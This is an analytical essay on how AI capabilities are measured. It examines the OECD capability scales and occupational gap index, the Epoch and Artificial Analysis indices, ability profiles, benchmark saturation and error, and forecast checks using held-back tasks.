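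The length of the task descriptions may also have affected the ratings. Experts had 19 per cent confidence that AI could carry out a chemical wave, a hair treatment that the survey described at length, and 35 per cent confidence that it could give a manicure, which had a short description. Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings. Kalamova suggests that a short description can make a task seem simpler than it is, but these tasks may also have been easier, as a manicure raises fewer safety concerns than putting chemicals on someone's head. The OECD could have tested the two explanations by giving half the panel a long description of a task and the other half a short description of the same task.

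The survey also listed the steps of each task and asked which ones AI could carry out independently, and these answers were more informative. In office work, most experts thought AI could use correct grammar and spelling, but they considered it harder for AI to write concisely and appropriately for a particular reader. In cosmetology, they thought AI could choose the right materials, but fewer than five of the 12 thought it could place rods correctly in a person's hair.

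Experts sometimes rated AI more favourably on the steps of a task than on the whole task. Both the robotics specialists and the other experts thought AI could handle the physical side of a manicure, yet their average confidence that it could do the whole task was only 35 per cent. In the discussion after the survey, experts pointed out that a robot might carry out each step efficiently and still fail because errors accumulate. They also stressed that cosmetologists and nurses have to deal with people, which a list of physical steps leaves out.

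The difference between the two average ratings can't show whether experts expected an integration failure. Suppose a task has four steps and nine of the 12 experts tick each one. The same nine may have ticked all four, or every expert may have left out one step, with three leaving out each, in which case nobody thinks AI can do them all. To find out whether experts expected an integration failure, the OECD would have to count how many of those who ticked every step still doubted that AI could do the task. That count would still be a forecast, because nobody tested a robot on the manicure.

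### Rating the capabilities behind each task

In September 2022 the OECD tried to make the ratings less dependent on the details of each job. It kept nine of the 13 tasks, dropping the written ones and those described in too little detail. For each task, it chose the most relevant of 18 capability categories that the McKinsey Global Institute had published in 2017, such as sensory perception and fine motor skills. Experts rated AI's current capability in the context of the task on a three-level scale, then rated the level a person would need.

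The task's score was the share of capabilities in which AI met or exceeded the human requirement, averaged over the experts. Kalamova acknowledges that a task can score highly even if AI can't do it. If a nursing task requires five capabilities and AI meets the requirement for four, the task scores 80 per cent, although the one shortfall could make the task impossible for AI. The scores only partly matched the confidence ratings from July, as one would expect if a single shortfall can prevent success.

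The experts found this survey difficult. They thought some categories overlapped or made little sense, and saw no good reason to separate navigation from mobility. The example of basic natural language generation was a web crawl result, which fits better under information retrieval. The lowest level of social and emotional sensing had the same examples as the lowest level of sensory perception (object detection, light status and temperature), so an expert who followed them would have rated the same ability twice.

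Experts also did not know what "human-level" meant or which accuracy thresholds separated the levels. They recommended at least five levels for most capabilities. Some assumed the machine would be a general-purpose humanoid robot, while others assumed it would be built for one job. Several expected more of people than of machines in tasks that involve social interaction, because customers accept some awkwardness from a machine that they would not accept from a nurse.

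Some experts didn't know whether to rate AI's language ability in general or in the particular task. This was a flaw in the design, because a general rating can be compared with the requirements of many jobs, while a task-specific rating already includes part of the job's difficulty. Ratings of the same capability varied from task to task, and for four of the 18 capabilities they came from only one or two tasks.

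Kalamova concludes that rating a complex task requires judging both the individual capabilities and their combination. The project decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks. One idea came from O*NET, a large American database of occupations that explains levels of ability with examples of work. A task could similarly illustrate a level of capability without anyone having to rate whether AI could do every part of it.

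### Nine capabilities and one rating rule

The OECD's scales, released in June 2025, use this idea. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them, and that 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Each scale has five levels. AI has already solved the problems at level 1, while a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

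The published rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Ideally, it would be based on formal tests taken by both people and machines. Where such tests don't exist, the OECD uses competitions, examples of individual systems and expert judgement. The evidence therefore varies greatly across the nine scales.

| Scale | AI's level in November 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
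| Language | About 3 | Benchmarks for half of roughly 40 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 for symbolic systems; mixed for language models | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Examples of current systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Three benchmarks, with questions rated by the demands they make |
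| Knowledge, learning and memory | About 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component capabilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, mostly informative about the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

A level 3 for knowledge means something different from a level 3 for vision. The knowledge rating comes from studying what kinds of information a system's design allows it to store, retrieve and learn. Studying the design can rule out abilities it doesn't support, but it can't show that the system uses an ability well. For example, a system that can store a customer's complaint may still fail to recall it when the customer calls again.

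The ratings also describe the state of the art, not any particular system. ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, were both at level 2 for social interaction. The OECD credits ChatGPT with strong social memory but notes that it has no body, whereas AIBO has a body but is worse at social problem solving. The OECD's evidence for creativity includes AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in games but could not write text. In 2024, the nine ratings combined the strengths of industrial robots, chatbots and game-playing programs.

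A single level can hide large differences within one system. On the problem-solving scale, language models were at level 3 in handling problems described in everyday language but closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could solve, so an average of 2 would describe neither ability. By contrast, symbolic systems at level 2, such as programs that plan deliveries, performed far better than people on well-defined problems.

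The vision scale is the only one whose evidence clearly includes both useful applications and separate capabilities. Its designers took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked relatively robustly. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The designers also collected ratings of 32 component capabilities, such as detecting an object or analysing its motion, from their own literature review, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o. About a third of the components were at level 2, and many were at levels 1 and 3. The OECD treats the similarity between the two sets of results as evidence that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance.

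This agreement supports the overall rating but provides little information about how well the applications integrate their components. Half the applications could be at level 2 because they depend on level 2 components or because they use level 3 components poorly, and the totals would be the same. To distinguish the two cases, the designers would have to list each application's components and compare their levels with the application's own. This would be a natural next step, since they rated both on the same five levels.

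### Higher levels with more integrated tasks

Tasks at the higher levels of these scales are usually both harder and more integrated. This is clearest in the vision and manipulation scales.

| Level | Typical vision task | Typical manipulation task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading postcodes | Packing cereal boxes from known positions |
| 2 | Detecting faces | Picking toy blocks off a table and putting them in a container |
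| 3 | Guiding an autonomous vehicle | Setting a table for a meal |
| 4 | Guiding a robot through varied kitchen work | Unloading a dishwasher |
| 5 | Understanding changing scenes in any environment | Helping a person to get dressed |

A level 1 vision system does one thing in nearly constant conditions, so testing it is much like an isolated-capability test. A level 3 system can perform several subtasks, such as detecting pedestrians and following their movement. A level 4 system can also use the result of one visual task as the input to another. A kitchen robot, for instance, has to recognise a pan, locate its handle, follow its own movement towards the handle and check that it has picked the pan up properly.

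The manipulation scale follows the same pattern. Level 1 robots need only move rigid boxes between known places. Level 5 robots handle slippery and flexible materials in cluttered spaces, collaborate with people, and refuse tasks that are beyond them. Collaboration and refusal involve more than dexterity, but they belong on the scale because a robot that dresses people would need them to do the job safely.

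Combining capabilities and tasks makes the scales easier to understand, because most readers can picture a robot unloading a dishwasher but would get little from a figure for grip accuracy. It also prevents a system from earning a top rating through a collection of narrow successes, because the higher levels require it to handle many objects and situations and to coordinate its actions.

When difficulty and integration rise together, a level can't show which of them is limiting AI. For example, one vision system might recognise every kitchen object in any light but be unable to use that information to guide a movement. Another might recognise only familiar objects in good light but reliably combine recognition, location and tracking. Both would fall short of level 4, but they need different research because the first lacks integration and the second needs better recognition. The second system's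 rating also wouldn't change if its recognition became much better but still fell slightly short of the level 4 description.

The remedy is to vary one demand at a time, as with test questions whose demands always rise together. Evaluators could test vision on very difficult images without requiring any further action, and test integration with objects that are easy to recognise. They could report both results next to the level.

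The metacognition scale, which covers how well a system judges its own knowledge and reasoning, shows that difficulty does not have to rise with integration. In its level 1 example, a robot must cook a vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup, for lactose-intolerant guests and tell the user how long it will take. In its level 5 example, an assistant must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and send it to someone called Jason. Cooking the soup involves far more physical coordination, but the file task is at the higher level because the assistant must decide what counts as a close enough match, whether it has access to the email system and when to conclude that it can't find the file.

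The scale's designers deliberately separated the complexity of a task from the need for metacognition, because they thought existing tests often confused the two. This helps the scale isolate one ability, but it makes the levels easier to misread, because an AI system that meets level 1 for metacognition may be far from able to make the soup.

Of the OECD's nine scales, robotic intelligence comes closest to measuring performance on complex tasks in the physical world, because it is meant to measure whether a machine can coordinate perception, movement, language and problem solving. Its levels range from a robotic vacuum cleaner to a home assistant for people with disabilities. No equivalent scale exists for a software agent that has to finish a week of office work. The demands of such work appear in the upper levels of the problem-solving and knowledge scales, which include scientific research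 and arguing legal cases.

### Overlaps among the nine scales

Putting integrated tasks at the top of each scale makes overlap between the scales almost inevitable. Only three of the language scale's six dimensions concern language in a narrow sense: meaning, the form of communication and the number of languages. The other three are access to knowledge, reasoning and learning. Poor reasoning can therefore limit a system's level on both the language and problem-solving scales.

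The OECD acknowledges that its social interaction scale integrates aspects of language, problem solving and physical embodiment. The problem-solving scale also includes a social ability, inferring people's intentions, at level 3. The ability to recognise one's own limits appears in the metacognition scale and in the upper levels of the manipulation and robotic intelligence scales.

Three of the OECD's 2024 ratings, all about level 3, may partly reflect the same limitation, which is that AI systems did not keep learning after training. According to the OECD, language models struggled partly because they were pre-trained and did not adapt, although they had other weaknesses as well. Knowledge, learning and memory was at level 3 partly because systems relied on static training. The OECD also said that better vision systems would need continuous learning. If developers solved continuous learning,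 all three ratings could eventually rise, and a reader might mistake one advance for three.

A system must meet the whole description of a level to reach it, so this overlap means that one weakness can limit its level on several scales at once. Each scale counts the weakness only once, which differs somewhat from the double counting in an average. But adding the levels together, or treating them as independent signs of progress, counts it more than once.

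Some overlap between scales is also useful. People use language to explain, persuade and draw conclusions, so a language scale without reasoning would measure mainly grammar and fluency. Current language models would probably score near the top of it, so policymakers would learn little from it. The OECD could keep reasoning in the language scale and publish which dimension prevents AI from reaching the next level. Readers could then see when the same weakness explains several ratings.

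The OECD's listed next steps include managing overlapping capabilities and making the benchmarks and human comparisons more consistent. The OECD says its later technical report acknowledges and addresses feedback from the peer review. The report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of its nine scales.

### The gap between AI and an occupation

The overlaps matter most when the OECD compares AI with whole occupations. In 2025, its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* proposed a way to make this comparison. Job experts would judge what level of each capability a sample of occupations and tasks requires. AI tools and statistical methods would then extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, which covers about 900 occupations. Analysts could then calculate the gap between the required levels and AI's current levels for each occupation.

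In May 2026 the OECD published the resulting AI Capability Gap index, in which a low value means that AI is close to meeting an occupation's requirements. Unlike Prunty and colleagues' suitability score, the index accounts for the level of each capability that the work requires.

The Canadian trade publication Wealth Professional reported some of the results in *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*

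| Group of occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry workers were at or near zero. At the other end were chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists and judges.

These figures can't be simple averages of the shortfalls on the nine scales. The largest possible shortfall on a five-level scale is 4, so an average could never reach 6.4. In Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the figure for each group is called a total gap index, which suggests a sum. The simplest version would be

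gap = sum over the nine scales of max(0, required level − AI's level).

The "max" prevents AI's surplus on one scale from cancelling a shortfall on another. Weights or rescaling could produce similar figures, but the simple version is enough to show how overlapping scales would affect a total.

The OECD's 2025 plan tentatively rates one teaching task, adapting lessons to pupils' needs and interests, at level 5 for language, level 5 for social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. If AI is at levels 3, 2 and 2, the shortfalls are 2, 3 and 2, for a gap of 7 on these three scales alone. But the three requirements overlap, because the teacher has to understand pupils to tailor feedback to each of them, respond to their emotions and work out why someone isn't following the lesson. If AI's main difficulty is understanding pupils, that one weakness accounts for much of the gap.

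If AI is at level 2 in manipulation, a task that requires level 5 manipulation and makes no other demand that AI can't meet would have a gap of 3. The index would place AI more than twice as far from the teaching task as from this one, although AI could do neither. That would be right if teaching needed seven separate advances, but misleading if one advance in understanding people closed most of the gap.

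A defender of the index could answer that adapting lessons makes heavy demands on language, social skill and problem solving, so it should have a large gap. This answer is reasonable if the total is meant to show how demanding an occupation is, but less convincing if it is meant to show how soon AI could meet those demands, because that depends on how many separate advances are needed.

Removing or merging related scales and recalculating the ranking would show how much the overlaps matter. The gap between office work (0.8) and social service (6.4) would probably remain, but food preparation and sales, only 0.1 apart, might easily change places.

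A sum also treats a level on one scale as equal to a level on any other. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 5 for creativity requires work equal to that of world-class creators, while level 5 for vision requires ordinary human sight. Being one level short in creativity may therefore not be the same shortfall as being one level short in vision, even though each adds 1 to the gap.

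A gap of zero between AI's capabilities and an occupation's requirements does not show that full automation is possible, although the 2025 plan said it would be. A system can have all the required capabilities and still fail to combine them. The capabilities may also not exist in one system, since the ratings describe the best of several kinds of system. For example, a job that needs level 3 language and level 2 manipulation could have no gap when the best language system was a chatbot and the best manipulator was a factory arm.

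When it presented the index in 2026, the OECD was more careful and called the result potential exposure. It said actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. That list should also include failure to integrate capabilities. The scale for robotic intelligence covers some of this risk in physical jobs, but a billing clerk's work depends much more on keeping records consistent and following up on missing information. Evaluators could check whether the near-zero gap is realistic by giving an AI agent a representative month of billing work, including disputed invoices.

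### Ratings from November 2024

The OECD finalised the ratings behind its 2025 indicators in November 2024, and AI has since advanced beyond them. The evidence for metacognition came from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the example for social interaction was ChatGPT 4o. METR's time horizons have grown from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for later models. The old description of language models as weak at reasoning no longer describes them well.

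The OECD planned its first regular update of the indicators for the beginning of 2026. It also planned to have a panel of experts answer monthly questions about abilities that public benchmarks do not cover, and it hoped to begin developing tests for neglected levels in 2027. The OECD said it would release the first full version of the indicators after collecting feedback and developing a systematic way to update them. In April 2026, a session at the OECD's *AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2026* (2026) introduced a database that uses the indicators to describe AI's implications for occupations.

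Outdated ratings have a large effect on the gap index. Wealth Professional reports that a one-level advance in AI's cognitive capabilities would extend exposure beyond clerical work to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management and the life sciences. Because reasoning contributes to several scales, an improvement in reasoning could produce much of that advance. Using the 2024 levels to assess today's systems would therefore overstate the gap between AI and many professional occupations.

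The latest benchmark scores won't be enough to update the ratings. The OECD notes that the level of a language task can change when researchers make its benchmark harder. The 2022 studies also showed how much a rating can depend on who is on the panel and how the task is described. If the OECD asked each new panel to rate GPT-4o again alongside current models, it could tell how much of any rise in the ratings came from better AI rather than from different raters.

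## Single scores, separate profiles and task tests kept as a check

The OECD's ratings go out of date because each update needs a new round of expert judgement. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can update their indices within days of a model's release, and both give each model a single number. Readers can follow one number from month to month, but they can't tell from it whether a model got better at answering questions or at finishing work. A publisher could instead report a separate score for each ability, or report only the ability scores and use task results to check whether those scores predict performance on tasks.

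### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. If they had simply averaged each model's scores, models that took easy tests would have come out ahead. They therefore estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

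Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose every slope is 1, and one model scores 50 per cent on test A and 27 per cent on test B. Test B must then be one unit harder than test A. If a second model took only A, a third took only B, and both scored 50 per cent, the third is one unit more capable than the second. A benchmark's slope depends on how quickly its scores rise from weaker models to stronger ones.

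To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusted these values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. To pick one, they fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of pronoun questions, at 0 and its slope at 1.

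The published index now uses a different fitting method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It keeps the equation but estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity, and it places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, and WeirdML have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.21 and 0.08). To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. WeirdML's lower slope therefore lets it distinguish models over a much wider range, but less sharply.

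*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Hong names that model and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two on the index. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other models, and they can change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, and the November brief gave it 169. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, all the data are fitted jointly, so new results for other models can shift a model's score even if its own results stay the same.

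A common scale allows comparisons that no single benchmark could support. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to study 12,668 academic papers that had tested language models. The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time.

The equation treats long tasks and short questions the same way. A benchmark of difficult software repairs and a quiz each contribute one percentage per model. The index only uses scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing their outputs in pairs. This excludes some work that has no single right answer, such as business reports that judges can only compare with each other.

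The index also does not adjust for overlap between benchmarks, which is reasonable for a scale intended to measure one capability. However, it treats two nearly identical benchmarks as independent evidence, so any error they share makes the published interval too narrow.

The current method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives the noisier ones less influence, but it counts as noise everything that a single capability can't explain. If some models are unusually good at coordinating long tasks, their task scores will be higher than the equation predicts, so the method will estimate that the task benchmark is noisy and give it less influence. Anything the tasks measure that the questions don't will then hardly affect the index.

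### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
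| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across business applications | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work on the command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research work on the command line | 70 | 15% |
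| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The model works as an agent over many steps in five of these tests, which together carry 60 per cent of the weight. The two question-and-answer tests in the general category carry 25 per cent, although they supply 4,000 of the 5,156 tasks. With these weights, Artificial Analysis has decided that finishing work matters more than answering questions, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate the index with other weights.

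On 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

Unlike Epoch's index, this one can include tests in which judges compare pieces of work. Artificial Analysis converts an AA-Briefcase rating into a score between 0 and 1 using the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that test in October with a rating of 1,812, which converts to about 0.66 and contributes 9.8 of a possible 15 points. The 500 and the 2000 are conventions, but they affect the test's influence on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same difference between two ratings count twice as much.

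Each of the four categories carries 25 per cent of the index's weight, so adding another coding test would not give coding more weight. But the categories overlap. Terminal-Bench counts under coding and Terminal-Bench-Science under science, although both require a model to work on the command line with the same agent software. Together they carry 25 per cent of the weight. The index is a plain weighted average and does not adjust for this overlap, so its effective weights differ from the published ones.

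AA-Omniscience contributes two figures, both based on the same 3,000 answers. The share of correct answers gets 10 per cent of the total weight, and a measure of how rarely the model makes things up gets 5 per cent. Artificial Analysis discloses that it uses both and wants to reward models that admit ignorance, so this isn't double counting, but a mistake in the answer key could affect both figures.

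AA-Briefcase reduces the dependence between tasks in a long project. Its projects run over several simulated weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run, and for later weeks it may receive standard files in place of its own earlier work. One bad spreadsheet in week one therefore can't ruin every later score. But this also means the test can't measure whether an agent would notice and repair its own mistake from week one, which is a large part of what makes a real project difficult.

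A model's score also depends on how much reasoning its settings allow. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, with maximum effort costing about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download), although its developer had not yet released the weights.

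The leader's margin over the best open-weights model depends on the choice of tests. It was 3 points in version 4.3 and 12 in version 5, which introduced harder tests and dropped several old ones. A reader comparing the two figures could mistake the effect of the new tests for a sudden drop in how open models compare with the leader. According to VentureBeat, an earlier rebuild in January 2026 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for tracking models over time.

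### A profile of ten abilities

Even two separate scores can reveal a difference that an overall score hides. When GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index with 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee also reported separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. For someone choosing a programming assistant, the software engineering index would have been a better guide than the overall ranking.

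Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a much fuller profile in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

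| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, but they show why a profile is useful. GPT-5's total of 57 suggests that it has a little more than half the ability of an educated adult. Its profile shows that it reads, writes and calculates as well as such an adult but can't store anything it learns. An engineer could act on the profile, and so could an employer, perhaps by giving the model only work that doesn't require it to remember earlier events.

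The profile also makes it easier to spot when a system relies on one capability to compensate for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers use very long prompts to make up for missing long-term memory, which can make a system seem more general than it is. This workaround would earn full credit on a task test, but a separate memory test would reveal the weakness, which is likely to matter once the information the system needs to remember no longer fits in the prompt.

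Adding the ten scores again lets high scores compensate for low ones. A system could reach 90 points with no ability to store memories, a condition that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Readers should therefore look at the lowest scores before the total.

A more basic criticism is that no score in the battery covers using the abilities together over many steps, so a system could get full marks for all ten and still fail to finish a week's work. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the abilities depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory, and some of their tests combine abilities like these. But a low mark on such a test counts only against the ability the test is assigned to, so the profile can't distinguish poor vision from a failure to combine vision with other abilities.

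Separate tests can't confirm the prediction that a system with all ten abilities at an adult's level would combine them as adults do. The prediction may be true, and integration may not be a further ability, since reasoning before answering prevented errors from building up in Sinha and colleagues' lookup-and-addition task.

Adding integration as an eleventh ability would not work well either, because any test of it would also require reading, reasoning and memory. A system that improved at reading would then gain points for both reading and integration. The publisher instead needs a figure for how well a system does on complex tasks compared with what its other scores predict.

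### Saturated questions and scarce tasks

Measurement error gives publishers a reason to prefer short questions. Suppose a quiz and a set of long tasks measure the same ability, but the quiz has a typical error of 1 point and the tasks have an error of 6. The most precise index would weight each test by 1 divided by the square of its error, so the quiz would get 97 per cent of the weight and the long tasks only 3 per cent.

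The rule is right only if both tests measure the same thing. In an index meant to cover useful work, the tasks should keep the weight the builder chose, because lowering it to reduce error would make the index a precise measure of something other than useful work. The builder should reduce the error by running more tasks instead.

The errors in the Artificial Analysis index are easy to estimate roughly. A model that can do 60 per cent of tasks like those in Terminal-Bench-Science would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points on a sample of 70:

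√(0.6 × 0.4 / 70) ≈ 0.059.

With only 70 tasks, a Terminal-Bench-Science score has an error of about 6 percentage points, which moves the whole index by about 0.9 points at the test's weight of 15 per cent. The same calculation for the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience gives an error of about 0.9 percentage points in accuracy, which moves the index by 0.1 points. Artificial Analysis runs each science task three times, which reduces the effect of luck on a given task but doesn't add new tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science by 63 to 59 per cent. Both models took the same 70 tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these errors suggest, but the lead could still easily come from the choice of tasks.

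Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) sets a good example by publishing margins of error with its scores. On APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5 per cent and the next four models scored between 40.8 and 45.3. The margins of about 6 points show that the lead was real and that the order of the other four was uncertain. According to Zhu, Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

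Short questions have a different weakness. Models soon answer nearly all of them correctly. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Zhu reports that Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Epoch AI says saturation usually takes one to three years. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, from its index because of saturation.

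Saturated tests lose precision as well as range. Under the S-shaped curve, the information that a question provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.02 when p is 98 per cent, so it takes 13 questions at 98 per cent to provide as much information as one at 50 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems were among the hardest that Ho and colleagues placed on their scale in 2025. A test with many questions can therefore have a small error in percentage points and still provide little information about which leading model is better.

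Complex-task tests also saturate. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, according to the same announcement, and Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the same month it dropped GPQA Diamond.

Published tests, including long tasks, can also leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct the results.

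Artificial Analysis has responded by keeping more of its material secret. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20 per cent of its index in version 4.1, 40 per cent in version 4.2 and 60 per cent in version 5. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also stops outsiders from finding faulty questions like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on long tasks also depend on the software around the model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite evidence from METR that, on some agent tasks, changing the way testers set up a model made much more difference than changing the model version. In their illustration, nine aspects of the set-up that each retain 95 per cent of a model's performance together retain only 63 per cent (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63), though they note that this is a simplification because real settings interact. A task score therefore describes a model together with its tools and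 settings, and a publisher should name all of them.

### Forecasts checked against held-back tasks

A publisher can keep long tasks out of the indicator and use them to check it. It publishes capability levels from isolated tests, uses those levels to forecast success on tasks that played no part in setting them, and then runs the tasks to check the forecasts.

Suppose an agency reports reading and planning on a common scale. System X is at level 3 in reading and level 2 in planning, and system Y is at level 2.5 in both. The agency has 150 secret office tasks, 50 of each of three kinds, and has rated their demands. It forecasts success with a rule it chose using earlier tasks and systems. The rule subtracts the task's demand from the system's level in each capability, then applies the S-shaped curve to the smallest margin. On invoice tasks that demand level 2 in both capabilities, X has margins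 of 1 in reading and 0 in planning, so its forecast success rate is σ(0), or 50 per cent.

| Tasks | Reading demand | Planning demand | X: forecast | X: result | Y: forecast | Y: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 2 | 1 | 73% | 72% | 62% | 50% |
| Reconcile invoices | 2 | 2 | 50% | 48% | 62% | 44% |
| Plan an audit | 1 | 3 | 27% | 28% | 38% | 20% |
| Average | | | 50% | 49% | 54% | 38% |

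The agency subtracts the average forecast from the average result and publishes the difference as an integration figure. X gets −1 and Y gets −16. Y's reading and planning levels stay at 2.5, because the isolated tests that produced them haven't changed.

Each result has one use. The isolated tests set the levels, the earlier tasks set the forecasting rule, and the 150 new tasks produce only the integration figure. If the agency lowered Y's planning level because of the audits and also published −16, it would count the same failures twice. The tasks would also no longer be a check on the levels, because levels adjusted to fit the tasks will predict them well.

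A missed forecast is easier to interpret when several systems take the same tasks. If X and Y had both fallen 16 points short, the agency should first have suspected its demand ratings or its forecasting rule. Because X scored as expected, the problem more likely lies with Y, which may combine its capabilities badly or lack one that the agency didn't measure. The shortfall alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

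With 150 independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error on Y's result is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 16-point miss. With 30 tasks, the margin would be about 17 points, and chance could explain the same miss. Uncertainty in the capability levels would widen both margins.

Parts of this design already exist. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with METR time horizons to work out how those horizons relate to their own capability score, then checked the relation on the other 40 per cent. But their score included some complex tasks, so they were not forecasting from isolated tests alone. Epoch AI also has an index and, from Hong's trial, separate results on tasks from its own work. However, the index does not predict how many of those tasks a model with a score of 174 should complete to the standard of an employee. The trial therefore shows that the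 leading models fell short of that standard, but it can't show whether they did worse than their scores would predict.

The main drawback is that the headline figures leave out the most useful evidence. In the example, X and Y have the same average capability level and Y has the better forecast, yet X finished more of the work. A minister who read only the levels would not learn this. The agency should print the task results, 49 and 38 per cent, beside the levels, but it can't average them into the levels without losing its independent check.

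Held-back tasks also become less useful over time. Developers learn what kinds of work the agency tests, details leak, and better systems eventually complete every task. The agency could replace a third of the tasks each year and publish the retired ones, which would let outsiders look for mistakes and help the agency improve its forecasting rule. The remaining two thirds would connect one year's results to the next. But new tasks are expensive and may not stay useful for long. Artificial Analysis added its version of GDPval to the index in January 2026 and dropped it that October.
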